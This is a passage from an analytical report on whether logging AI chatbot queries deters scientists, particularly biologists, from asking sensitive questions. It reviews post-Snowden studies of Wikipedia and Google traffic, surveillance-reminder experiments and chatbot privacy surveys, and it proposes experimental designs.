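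Asking a colleague instead of an AI tool can be an improvement, because a colleague may know that a published method doesn't work or may ask why the experiment is worth doing. But some scientists have no suitable colleague, and others would be embarrassed to ask. Saha (2025), in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, argues that chatbots became popular partly because they seem to offer private interaction without judgement. A student who asked a chatbot basic questions to avoid looking foolish may not start asking her supervisor instead.

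The most serious response to being recorded is to drop the research question. A scientist might do this if she expects the subject itself, rather than any single query, to generate flags for years. Science then loses the project unless someone else takes it up. But monitoring does some good if the prospect of review makes a researcher think harder about a dangerous experiment and she drops it because the benefits are too small.

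A fall in the number of queries doesn't show how scientists responded to being recorded. A hundred missing queries could mean that scientists took a hundred questions to colleagues instead, or that they abandoned a single vaccine project.

### Objections and how to test them

Defenders of logging can reply that it is meant to deter people who want to make weapons, and that any questions that disappear may be the ones that should. This is Schauer's benign deterrence, and it is a good reason to keep some form of monitoring, but it doesn't explain a large fall in traffic well. In the earlier invented example, 10 million exchanges included about 85,000 on pathogen biology and only 10 malicious ones. If questions on pathogen biology fell by 5% after an announcement about logging, about 4,250 exchanges would be missing, of which at most 10 could have been malicious.

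Whether a fall in sensitive queries is a harm depends on who stopped asking. A fall among scientists with confirmed identities and approved projects would count as a harm, especially if they kept asking equally technical questions about harmless subjects. If those scientists carried on as before and the fall came from accounts with disguised locations or false names, the defenders of logging would be right.

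Another reply is that people adapt. Users may be nervous when they first hear about a log but forget it within a month. Some support comes from what the economist Alessandro Acquisti calls the privacy paradox, in which people say they value privacy but give it up for small rewards. Penney notes that Acquisti has also found the opposite, that people who start out with more privacy act to keep it. Scientists who have only used logged tools might therefore care less about logging than those who had unlogged tools and lost them.

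To test this, researchers would need to follow the same users for a year or more and check regularly that they still knew about the log. To support the objection, both the number and the kind of questions would have to recover fully, because users might ask as many questions as before but replace specific or unusual ones with safer ones. Sherif's volunteers had adapted too, in that they gave the group's answer even when the group was not in the room.

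The hardest objection to answer is that nobody could ever disprove a claim of chilling, because silence counts as evidence of fear and anyone who speaks up counts as an exception. Courts have struggled with this. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists challenged a US Army programme that kept files on protesters. Askin (2009) recounts in *Chilling Effect* that the Supreme Court ruled against them five to four, partly because people willing to sue in their own names had obviously not been chilled. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court dismissed claims of chilling from government surveillance as "too speculative".

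The conformity theory is especially open to this objection. Penney argues that chilling can make people quieter, but that it can also encourage abusive posts where abuse is the norm. If both less speech and more aggressive speech count as support for the theory, almost any result will. Researchers can test it only if they establish what the norm is before they look at the behaviour.

To test fairly for a chilling effect, researchers would first specify which topics logging should affect, in what direction and by how much. They could then randomly assign biologists to a tool that keeps logs or one that does not, tell each group truthfully which it has, and give both the same dual-use problem to solve. Worse or more cautious work from the logged group would be evidence of a chilling effect. If the groups performed equally well and turned to other tools and colleagues equally often, that would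 be evidence against one, provided the study was large enough to detect a modest difference.

Researchers could then vary the conditions in the table. If promising a quick appeal led scientists to ask the missing questions, they had most likely held back for fear of being mistakenly accused. An effect from seeing senior colleagues ask similar questions would instead suggest conformity.

A provider could not use its logs alone to test whether being recorded changes what scientists ask, because the group that was not logged would leave no records to compare. An experiment lasting a few hours would also miss research that scientists never begin. To detect that, researchers would have to compare several years of grant applications and publications in subjects that attract flags with those in similar subjects that do not.

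## Web traffic before and after surveillance became known

A natural experiment has let researchers make this kind of comparison for ordinary web users. On 6 June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA). They showed that the agency was collecting internet traffic on a vast scale, partly from companies such as Google. Wikipedia and Google already kept counts of page views and searches, so researchers could see what people looked up before and after they learned that the government might be watching.

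Social scientists call this a natural experiment, meaning that something outside their control changed people's circumstances at a known moment. In a 2014 Pew survey quoted in Penney's *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018), 87% of US adults had heard something about the surveillance, though only 43% had heard a lot. Because the news reached almost everyone at once, researchers had no uninformed group to compare with and had to estimate what people would have looked up without Snowden's disclosures.

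### How an interrupted time series works

The usual method is interrupted time series analysis. Researchers measure something at regular intervals, fit a straight line to the figures from before the event, extend the line past the event, and compare it with the later figures.

Suppose an article gets 100, 110, 120 and 130 views in the four months before an event, and 110, 105, 100 and 95 in the four months after. On the old trend it would have had 140 views in the first month after the event, so the immediate drop is 30. The trend has also changed, from a gain of 10 views a month to a loss of 5. By the fourth month the article gets 95 views instead of the 170 expected on the old trend, a difference of 75. Comparing the averages before and after the event would miss most of this, because the average falls only from 115 to 102.5.

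As an equation:

views = *a* + *b* × month + *c* × after + *d* × months since

"After" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on, and "months since" counts up from zero, starting in the first month after the event. In the example, *b* is 10, the immediate change *c* is −30 and the change in trend *d* is −15.

The method works only if the earlier trend reliably predicts what would have happened without news of the surveillance. Suppose a bombing pushes the fourth month's views up from 130 to 190. The best-fitting line through 100, 110, 120 and 190 predicts 200 views for the fifth month instead of 140. If the article then gets the 140 views it would have had anyway, the calculation gives a drop of 60 that news of the surveillance did not cause.

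### Terrorism articles on Wikipedia

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, applied this method to traffic from January 2012 to August 2014 on 48 English Wikipedia articles, which received about 81 million views in that time. He took the topics from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. They include topics a nervous reader might avoid, such as "dirty bomb" and "biological weapon", and others that seem harmless, such as "Pakistan" and "nationalism".

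To check this, Penney asked 415 internet users to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to get into trouble for reading about each topic and how likely they were to avoid it if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average ratings were 1.95 for trouble and 2.62 for avoidance. "Biological weapon" scored 3.18 for avoidance and "Nigeria" 2.07. Since 3 is the midpoint, raters did not expect to avoid the typical topic even under monitoring.

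Average monthly views of the 48 articles fell by 19% after the disclosures, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million. In an interrupted time series analysis, views dropped immediately by 995,085, about a third, and the trend did not change significantly.

The article on Hamas distorted these figures. It had 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel and Hamas were fighting, against about 72,000 in an ordinary month. The second spike came near the end of the series and pulled the later trend upwards. When Penney removed the article, the immediate drop shrank to 693,617 views, or 24%, and the later trend changed from a gain of 41,421 views a month to a loss of 26,092. He reported both sets of results, but for the full set of articles, the evidence of a lasting effect appears only when the Hamas article is left out.

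He then compared the 30 articles he judged most sensitive with articles that should not worry anyone.

| Articles | Drop in June 2013 | Trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sensitive terrorism articles | 26% | Reversed, from growth to decline |
| 23 on domestic security | 19%, or 7% after a statistical correction | No significant change |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2%, not significant | Continued to decline |
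| 26 of the most popular | About 7%, not significant | No significant change |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Continued to grow |

The correction in the second row accounts for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the previous month's. Penney describes the uncorrected 19% drop as not statistically significant, but his appendix gives a *p*-value of 0.010, which is significant by the usual standard. The security group looks clearly different from the terrorism group only after the correction.

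Penney concluded that the results were consistent with a chilling effect. Even if 15 points of the fall reflected a general dip in Wikipedia's traffic, about 10 points remained. He thought general unease about surveillance explained the effect better than fear of prosecution, since he knew of no evidence that anyone had been punished for reading Wikipedia.

His figures also cast doubt on that explanation. Of the 693,617 missing views, the 30 sensitive articles lost 225,867, or about 26% of what the old trend predicted for them. The other 17 lost 467,750, or about 22%. Apart from "ammonium nitrate", which Penney had set aside as an outlier, those 17 articles were mostly on mild topics such as Iran, Nigeria and pirates. If fear caused the fall, the alarming articles should have lost a much larger share of their views than the mild ones, but the difference was small.

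### The dispute in court

Penney was an expert witness for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, in its lawsuit against the NSA over surveillance. The US Department of Justice hired a statistician, Alan Salzberg, to examine his work. In *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019), Salzberg argued that the fall began before the disclosures, since total views without the Hamas article peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May. When he moved the break in the model to May or April, he still found a significant reversal.

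The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 is an obvious alternative explanation for the drop in views. "Ammonium nitrate" had 138,363 views that month, against an average of about 49,000 in March and May, and Salzberg found that views of "jihad" briefly more than doubled. A spike just before the surveillance became known steepens the earlier trend line and exaggerates the drop.

In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2019) answered that most of the fall came later. Total views fell by 9% between April and May, and by a further 27% between May and July. He also compared possible break dates by leaving out one month at a time and checking how well the model predicted it. A June break gave better predictions than one in March, April or May in 46 of 48 tests, including tests without "jihad" and "ammonium nitrate". But the tests overlap heavily. For example, some used a group's total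 views and others its average, which are the same figures on a different scale. The results still make it harder to attribute the whole fall to the bombing.

Part of the fall may have been seasonal. Salzberg found that views dropped in summer, and six of the 15 months after the disclosures were summer months, against three of the 17 before. Penney saw no reason why people would read about terrorism in spring but not in summer. Student use could be a reason, since his 2016 article cites a survey in which 52% of college students used Wikipedia frequently. But a summer lull can't explain why views stayed low from December 2013 to August 2014.

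Salzberg's argument from individual articles is weaker, because traffic could have dropped in June 2013 without having peaked in May. He pointed out that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013 and only two had it in May. The other 11 peaked in June or later, fewer than the 22 or 23 expected if the busiest months had been spread evenly. His count is therefore consistent with less reading in the later period, but it doesn't show when the change happened.

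Salzberg's criticism of the comparison groups was stronger. Control groups should follow the same trend as the terrorism articles before the event, but views of the terrorism articles had been rising while those of the infrastructure articles fell and those of the security articles showed no clear trend. Salzberg also suspected that the keywords, which dated from 2011, were out of date. They included al-Qaeda but not Islamic State, whose article averaged more than 600,000 views a month from July 2015. Some readers may have switched to other articles as the news changed. Penney replied that Salzberg had offered no evidence that the keywords were out of date, and that choosing topics by hand would have introduced its own bias.

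Penney's figures for the terrorism articles excluded visits from mobile phones, so a reader who switched from a computer to a phone would have looked like one who had stopped reading them. His series for Wikipedia as a whole, which continued to grow, included phones. Salzberg ran the same model on Wikipedia's overall traffic with and without phones. Both series dropped in June 2013, and one also had a significant change in trend. This was presumably the series without phones, because Penney had found no significant change in trend when phones were included. If so, some of the apparent long-term chilling effect may have been readers switching to phones, although Penney's smaller comparison groups did not show the same reversal.

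The *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) analysed the articles separately instead of adding their views together. The estimated effects were the same size, but some were no longer statistically significant. The court eventually dismissed the case after the government invoked state secrets, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*, so the outcome does not settle which expert was right. Supporters of the lawsuit still cited a "measurable chilling effect" on Wikipedia in a press release carried by Common Dreams (2023).

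### Google searches

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) used Google Trends to follow 282 search terms in eleven countries. Priceonomics reports that the list included the Homeland Security keywords. Popular search terms served as a rough control. Independent raters scored each term on several kinds of sensitivity, such as whether searching for it might get the user into trouble with the US government or embarrass them if a friend found out.

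Searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5% after June 2013, according to Penney's summary of the study. The revised version, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), reports that people across countries made fewer searches that they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. These were the main searches affected in the United States. Priceonomics, writing about the earlier version, reported that users in other countries also cut back on personal terms such as "escorts" and "gender reassignment", but Americans did not. This may be because the US law behind some of the surveillance allows the NSA to target only people outside the United States.

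The press made the effect sound much larger than it was. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) described the change as small but definite, and called the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a "wild exaggeration". StatsChat also read the early version as showing this change only in the US, so the pattern by country is less certain than the fall itself.

Google Trends reports a term's share of all searches, scaled from 0 to 100, not the number of searches. If the number of sensitive searches stayed the same while total searches grew by 5%, their share would fall by nearly 5% even though no one had been deterred. Comparing sensitive terms with popular ones solves this only if the growth affects both equally. IZA World of Labor adds that Google does not describe its method in enough detail, and that a keyword's significance can change over time.

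Marthews and Tucker also could not track people who searched for the same thing elsewhere. In Wittes's post *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker acknowledged that some users abroad might switch to search engines outside the US. Google's figures would then omit their searches even though they had found their answers.

Both studies found a fall after the same event, and because they have different weaknesses, together they make some real effect more likely than either would alone. The Google figure is probably the better guide to the size of the effect, because the Boston bombing and the move to phones may both have inflated the Wikipedia figure.

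### How long it lasted and whom it harmed

The evidence is mixed on whether the effects lasted. Sören Preibusch followed searches on Microsoft's Bing and use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, from May 2013 to January 2014. According to Penney, he found that people took more care of their privacy at first but that the change "faded quickly". But in a later review, *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, Tucker still saw a meaningful chilling effect in the research that followed the disclosures.

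For Wikipedia, Salzberg added data from July 2015 to November 2018. In many of those months, average views of the terrorism articles returned to about the level of the busiest months before June 2013. Penney objected that only the new figures included views from phones, which added more than 100,000 views to the Hamas article in a single month. Salzberg replied that the later figures still matched those of 2012 to 2014 after he corrected for phones. Even that would not prove that the chill had ended, because without it, events such as the Paris attacks of November 2015 might have pushed views higher still. But a downward trend lasting 15 months is not enough evidence to claim a permanent effect.

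Neither study measured harm. Penney worries that citizens who avoid reading about terrorism will be less able to take part in debates about it. This is plausible, but he counted page views, not people. He also acknowledges that he could not tell whether readers found the same material elsewhere. Someone who is only idly curious about car bombs may lose nothing by not looking them up.

### From web users to scientists

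Scientists might be harder to deter than Wikipedia's readers because they need answers for their work. Penney suggested that views of the Hamas article may have spiked partly because people wanted to know about the fighting in Gaza badly enough to override any worry about surveillance. He also considered that the fighting might have attracted unusual readers who cared less about being watched. A virologist in the middle of an experiment has a pressing need too, but she also has a career to protect, which might make her easier to deter.

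Logging by an AI provider should be less frightening than NSA surveillance, at least to users who don't expect the government to obtain the logs. The government can prosecute people, while a provider's usual sanction is to close an account. But people can read Wikipedia without signing in, whereas a query log is usually tied to an account. A page view for "biological weapon" also reveals much less about a reader than a conversation about a particular mutation.

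The web studies also depended on a sudden revelation. Scientists who accept a provider's terms when they sign up may never have one, so there is often no date for a before-and-after comparison. A policy change could provide that date. For example, when Anthropic began to require data retention for its most capable models, it could have compared how many questions verified biologists asked about pathogens before and after the announcement. It would have needed only weekly totals by subject, not the text of the questions. Biologists' questions about harmless subjects would have been a good comparison because they follow the same academic calendar.

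Even then, the result would have been hard to interpret, because Fable 5 introduced tighter restrictions on biology at the same time as the retention requirement. Biologists who asked it fewer questions about pathogens might have been trying to avoid being logged, or might have grown tired of refusals.

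## Experiments and surveys on people who know they are recorded

An experiment can separate the effects of two changes that happened together, such as a new logging policy and new restrictions, because the researcher controls both. She tells a random half of her participants that someone is watching, tells the other half nothing, and asks everyone the same questions. But most participants only report what they would do, and they have little at stake.

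### Reminders of surveillance

Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher, ran one of the first experiments of this kind in January 2015 and published it in 2016. She was interested in the "spiral of silence", in which people who think they hold a minority view keep it to themselves, according to Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*. She recruited 255 US adults through a survey firm. Three times during the survey, 121 of them read a reminder that the National Security Agency "does monitor the online activities of individual citizens" and that the researchers could not prevent this. The others saw no message. Everyone then looked at an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes on Islamic State and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to like it, share it, comment on it or write their own post.

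The reminder had no detectable effect on willingness to speak out, either on average or among people with minority views as a group. An effect appeared only when Stoycheff also took into account whether people thought surveillance was justified. Among those who had read the reminder and approved of surveillance, people were less willing to speak out the more they believed the public disagreed with them. This result is fragile because it depends on dividing 255 people in three ways at once. Stoycheff also asked about approval after showing the reminder, which may have changed some of the answers. If the result is right, though, approving of surveillance does not protect people from its effects, so the many biologists who presumably agree that someone should watch for bioweapons might still hold back.

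In a later experiment with 540 US participants, Stoycheff varied a website's privacy policy to mention either cookies, which track visitors, or content moderation. This account comes from the review of earlier work in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026). Both versions provoked negative feelings, but only the one about cookies made people less willing to express political views. Adding a national security justification reduced some of the fear but did not make people more willing to speak. If an AI provider explains its logs as a defence against bioweapons, scientists might likewise feel reassured but still hold back their questions.

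Festic and colleagues' own experiment followed 827 German-speaking Swiss internet users for six weeks in 2023. Every three days, participants saw a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject. Each time, there was a 70% chance that both would mention data collection. For example, one day some participants read about abortion bans in US states, while others read about women deleting period-tracking apps because of the bans. All participants then said how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the subject, and whether they were comfortable searching for information about it. Those comfortable searching had to paste in a link to what they found. On some subjects, participants were also asked a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against COVID.

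Mentioning data collection lowered comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. It also multiplied the odds of being comfortable with searching by 0.87 and the odds of answering the personal question by 0.77. The odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't. If 70 people in 100 would normally be comfortable with searching, the odds are 70/30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 0.87 gives 2.03, or about 67 people in 100, which is three fewer than without the reminder.

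The link makes this a better guide to scientists' behaviour than most survey answers, because participants had to go and find something. But it isn't clear that feeling watched caused the whole effect. The articles raised people's sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, about a quarter of the fall in comfort with sharing opinions. Readers of an article about women deleting their apps also learn that other people have become cautious, and under Penney's conformity theory that could be enough to make them cautious too. Festic and colleagues also dropped two of the 19 topics because the articles on them had not made people feel more watched, and dropping them may have made the effect look slightly larger.

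The effect did not clearly grow with repeated exposure. People who happened to see more of the articles about data collection were somewhat less comfortable with searching, but not detectably less comfortable with sharing opinions or personal information. This test was weak because most participants saw a similar number of articles. Women, older people and those with less education were less comfortable from the start, but there was no consistent sign that the reminders affected them more than others. In focus groups with 33 participants, some said they held back more in everyday life than in the study because they trusted the university. Festic and colleagues therefore think they underestimated the effect.

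In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) asked 5,025 people in Kazakhstan sensitive questions and recorded whether they answered. The government there monitors the internet and represses journalists. Before the questions, one group read that the government might have access to information about their online activity, and another read that encryption would keep their answers confidential. People who read about surveillance answered 3.3 percentage points fewer of the sensitive questions than a control group did. The promise of encryption had no detectable effect.

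The fall was 6.1 points among people who regularly followed foreign media and 0.9 points among everyone else. Karpa argues that well-informed people are more cautious because they know which subjects are dangerous. A laboratory head who knows the biosecurity rules better than her students do may be more cautious for the same reason. His result on encryption suggests that people who have become wary are not easily reassured, so zero data retention may not reassure scientists much either. But Kazakhs have good reason to doubt a promise of privacy, and a scientist might trust a contract her university has negotiated more than they would trust such a promise.

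Other experiments have found no effect. In one listed by Festic and colleagues, teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection did not significantly change their behaviour. The larger experiments did find effects, but these were small, about the size of the 5% fall in sensitive Google searches after the Snowden disclosures.

### What people expect and remember

Surveys produce much larger numbers. In March 2014, Penney asked 1,212 US internet users to predict how they would react to several kinds of threat. For most questions, they rated their agreement with a statement such as "I would be more careful about what I search for online". The percentages combine those who agreed strongly or somewhat or, in the first column, those who would be much or somewhat less likely to speak.

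| Imagined situation | Less likely to speak or write on certain topics | More careful about what they say | More careful about what they search for |
|---|---|---|---|
| They receive a legal notice about something they did online | 75% | 81% | 59% |
| The government monitors online activity | 62% | 78% | 78% |
| A friend posts about receiving a legal notice | Not reported | 76% | 77% |
| A vague new law bans cyberbullying | 39% | 69% | Answers spread almost evenly |
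| An internet company monitors online activity | Not reported | 61% | 65% |

Company monitoring, the closest of these to a query log, worried people less than government monitoring, but nearly two thirds still expected to search more carefully. A legal notice sent to a friend affected people's searching more than one sent to them. Penney suggests this was because the friend's notice concerned illegal downloads, which people find by searching. If so, people become careful about whatever activity got someone into trouble, and news of a colleague flagged for a chatbot query would mainly affect chatbot queries.

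Penney also asked what people would do if they received a legal notice they believed was mistaken. Only 34% said they would challenge it, 36% said they would not, and 30% didn't know. Among those who would not challenge it or didn't know, 81% gave cost as a reason and 53% wanted to avoid trouble. Scientists who are wrongly flagged may react the same way, in which case the number of successful appeals, if providers published it, would be well below the number of false positives.

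Younger people and women were more likely to expect some of these effects, but the associations were weak. The correlation between age and careful searching under company monitoring, for example, was −0.08, where 0 means no association and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

PEN America, which campaigns for writers' freedom of expression, surveyed 528 of its members in October 2013, four months after the first Snowden stories. PEN America's *Survey* reports that 85% were worried about government surveillance. PEN America's *Government Spying Causing American Writers to Self-Censor* reports that 16% had avoided writing about controversial topics and another 11% had seriously considered it. *Survey* gives the share who "have censored their ideas" as 27%, which appears to be the sum of the two groups. The 16% figure is a better measure of self-censorship, because the other 11% had only considered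 avoiding a topic. Even 16% may be too high for writers in general, since members who worried about surveillance had more reason to fill in the survey.

In a follow-up in other countries, PEN (2015) concluded that self-censorship among writers in liberal democracies was approaching the levels in non-democratic states. Some of the writers feared consequences just for researching certain topics. That fear is closer to a scientist's situation than a fear of publishing is. But a novelist can usually change topics more easily than a virologist with a five-year grant to study influenza.

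People who believe they are being watched do not always report changing their behaviour. Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* cites a 2007 survey of Muslim Americans, in which 70.7% believed that the government was monitoring Muslims' internet use but 89.1% said they had changed nothing online. Most (77.2%) didn't know any other Muslims who had changed their behaviour to avoid scrutiny. Respondents may have got used to being watched or decided that they had nothing to hide. Some may not have wanted to tell a stranger that they had begun to avoid certain websites.

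### Why predictions exceed behaviour

Penney's respondents could say they would be more careful without giving up an answer they needed, and they had read about the threat immediately before the question. A scientist with a deadline has a reason to ask the AI tool, and she may have last thought about logging when she accepted the terms of service a year ago. "More careful" could also mean anything from abandoning a subject to hesitating before pressing a key.

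Many people can become more cautious while their total behaviour changes only a little. Suppose that 78% of users become more careful after learning of government surveillance, the share of Penney's respondents who predicted they would, and that all users make the same number of sensitive searches. If each careful user drops one sensitive search in 16, the total falls by 0.78 / 16, or about 5%. Sensitive searches on Google fell by roughly this much. Penney's respondents could therefore have been right about themselves, even though the 78% figure alone suggests a much larger effect.

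In a 2020 survey listed by Festic and colleagues, between 20% and 45% of 1,202 Swiss internet users said they had held back in various online activities because of data collection. The survey covered everything they could remember. The experiment by some of the same researchers found a much smaller effect, but it tested how people who had lived with data collection for years responded to one more reminder of it. An experiment of this kind can't show how people would behave if nobody had ever collected their data.

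Self-reports can also be too low, because they miss the unnoticed conformity that Kaminski and Witnov described.

### What chatbot users say about privacy

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they did not expect their conversations to remain private. Yet 47.0% said they discussed health with ChatGPT, 35.3% personal finances and 12.7% legal questions.

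Each participant also rated 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations, judging how appropriate each was and how much it would concern them. The researchers randomly varied the recipient, the country, the purpose, the kind of conversation, whether the user had consented, and whether anyone had anonymized the text or removed personal details. In one scenario, a government agency might receive all of a participant's conversations to fight terrorism, after asking for consent.

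Only consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details made a detectable difference. It did not matter whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company, or whether the purpose was to fight terrorism, study the risks of AI or personalise advertising. Participants treated conversations about work no differently from the rest.

If scientists feel the same way, a provider will gain little acceptance by stressing that its logs protect the public. It would gain more by asking for consent and removing names from the text reviewers see. But a provider monitoring for misuse can't remove identities altogether, because it has to be able to find the account behind a serious threat. The scenarios also involved sharing conversations with someone else, and people may be more tolerant of a provider that stores conversations and checks them with software.

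Many users know little about how chatbots record them. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) reports a survey of 267 US chatbot users recruited mainly through social media. Participants seldom read privacy policies and reported moderate concern about privacy risks. They were unwilling to share credit card and social security numbers but more relaxed about sharing their preferences. Frequent users were more likely to manage their privacy settings. People who never read the policy can't be deterred by its terms on logging, so researchers surveying scientists would need to ask first whether they know that the log exists.

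Gumusel and colleagues took their categories of personal data from studies of the early web. The sensitive category included medical data, and the other included a person's favourite snack and television programme. An unpublished protein structure doesn't clearly fit either category, although a biologist might guard one more closely than her phone number.

DuckDuckGo's *Survey* polled 1,944 US adults in June 2026. Among AI users, 32% said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. Only 25% of respondents knew that law enforcement could subpoena AI chats, and 43% knew none of six basic facts about how companies store, review and disclose them. DuckDuckGo has a commercial interest in these results, because it uses the same article to promote its own chatbot service, Duck.ai, as a safer place to chat. The 32% figure is still plausible,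 given how many of Tran and colleagues' participants discussed their health.

### Why people disclose things they worry about

Privacy worries may still matter to chatbot users despite these findings. A person can worry about a log and still find the answer worth the risk, as the virologist did in the earlier example. The surveys also count only what people disclosed. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a rash but left out her HIV status would count as having discussed health, and someone who avoided chatbots would not be in a survey of ChatGPT users.

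How open people are with a chatbot also depends on whom they are hiding things from. A man who tells a chatbot about his drinking may be hiding it from his wife and may not care whether an engineer in California reads it. A scientist is likely to fear a different audience, such as a rival, a funder or a security officer. She might ask a chatbot the basic statistics questions she would be ashamed to ask a colleague, but not tell it her best unpublished idea, which she might discuss with a colleague.

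Two small studies measured what people disclosed instead of asking them about it. In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*, Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024) had 41 people, mostly university students and staff, answer questions about their pets, graduation ceremonies and morning routines, ten in a chatbot and ten on a form. Chatbot replies averaged 38 characters, compared with 22 on the form, and contained slightly more details that could identify someone. Participants who knew more about privacy did not consistently protect themselves better.

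Ive and colleagues promised anonymity and sent nothing to an outside AI company, so the study shows how people behave when they have unusually little to fear. The participants were more like scientists than those in most of the other studies, but their task, describing a cat, didn't put any grants at risk.

In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) observed ten computer science students working in a copy of ChatGPT. The tasks, such as drafting emails and summarising documents, contained invented names, addresses and health or financial details. The students did not know the study was about privacy. In the first session, they concentrated on the work and showed little concern about what they sent. In the second, whenever they tried to send a message containing details such as names or social security numbers, a panel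 appeared and offered to remove, generalise or fake them. The students then began to protect information, sometimes by hand.

All ten students used the plain version first, so practice may explain some of the change, and ten people are too few to estimate the size of the effect. Still, the study supports Penney's expectation that a warning on the user's own screen has more influence than a general policy. The students generally edited their messages and continued with the task. Biologists who saw a logging notice as they sent a question might likewise make it vaguer more often than they withheld it.

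### An experiment with working scientists

None of these studies gave working scientists a research problem under different logging terms. To run the randomised test outlined earlier, which would do this, researchers could recruit biologists, verify their identity and employer, and give them all the same model with the same refusal rules. One group would see a notice beside the text box saying that the tool deletes everything at the end of the session. The other group's notice would say that the tool keeps everything for 30 days, that software checks it for misuse, and that a person may read whatever the software flags.

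The tasks should include both harmless and dual-use subjects, chosen with a biosafety officer, and both published data and the scientist's own unpublished results. If logging made work worse only on dual-use subjects, the likely cause would be fear of a mistaken accusation. If it made work worse whenever the data were unpublished, the scientists were probably worried about leaks.

Only one group would leave logs, so the main outcome has to be measured outside the tool. Each scientist would submit a short research plan, and experts who did not know which notice the scientist had seen would score it. One measure could be the share of plans that correctly handle a technical point that a specific question to the tool would have settled. Scientists would also list their other sources, to show whether they had asked a colleague or another tool instead.

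The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. Let *p*₁ be the share of plans that deal with the point when nothing is logged, and *p*₂ the share when everything is. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If logging lowered the share from 60% to 50%, each group would need 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 scientists. For a drop of only three points, roughly the size of the effect in Kazakhstan, each group would need about 4,230, which is more volunteers than most fields of biology could supply.

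Festic and colleagues' design could avoid this problem, because each participant saw both kinds of article and served as her own comparison. If every scientist completed 20 short tasks, ten with logging and ten without, about 420 scientists would provide as many plans under each condition as the larger study. But a notice that kept changing would reveal the experiment's purpose. Switching each scientist only once, halfway through, with the order of the two conditions chosen at random, would make the purpose less obvious.

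Researchers could also measure in money how much scientists mind being logged. Each scientist would write down a question and name the smallest payment for which she would send it through the logged tool instead of the unlogged one. The researchers would then draw a payment at random. If it was at least as high as her figure, she would receive it and use the logged tool. Otherwise, she would use the unlogged tool and receive nothing. She would have no reason to exaggerate, because if she would accept $10 but named $40, she would miss out on a $25 payment she wanted. Her figure would estimate the extra cost she attaches to being logged, which is *p* × *C* + *L* in the earlier decision rule.

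Fear is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. A university running one has to protect participants from real harm, and participants who know this have less reason to hold back. The experiment would probably underestimate the chilling effect, as Festic and colleagues believe theirs did.

A provider about to introduce logging could study its effect when the stakes are real by starting it at different universities in random order over a year, while keeping the model and its restrictions the same. Each month, biologists at universities with logging could be compared with those at universities still without it. Software could count questions by subject and by how specific they were, then discard the text wherever logging had not started. The study would need many universities, since colleagues influence one another. An outside group should control the random order and publish the result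 whatever it is, because the provider would have an interest in finding no effect.

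## What security rules have done to biologists' research

Some biologists have worked for decades under scrutiny that no university could safely recreate in an experiment. In the United States, a scientist who wants to handle anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus must pass a government background check and keep detailed records of the material. None of these rules covered questions to an AI tool, and they brought paperwork and delay as well as surveillance, so it is hard to tell which burden had which effect.

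### More papers, but fewer per dollar

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could seriously harm public health. Congress first regulated them in 1996, after a member of the Aryan Nations illegally obtained plague bacteria from a US culture collection, as Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) recount in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*. These rules covered transfers between laboratories. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act barred certain people from handling select agents, and a 2002 law required laboratories to register and their staff to be vetted.

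In 2010 Dias, Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a bibliometric study of the rules' effects, counting papers and authors rather than asking scientists how they felt. They compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not on the list.

By most measures, the regulated fields grew. Scientists published more papers a year, and new authors kept joining. According to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), US scientists did not leave in large numbers, and a few institutions did not become gatekeepers. However, turnover among authors rose in the regulated fields but not in *Klebsiella* research.

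The number of papers per million dollars of research funding fell sharply. *Pathogen Security* gives the averages, from which the last column follows.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

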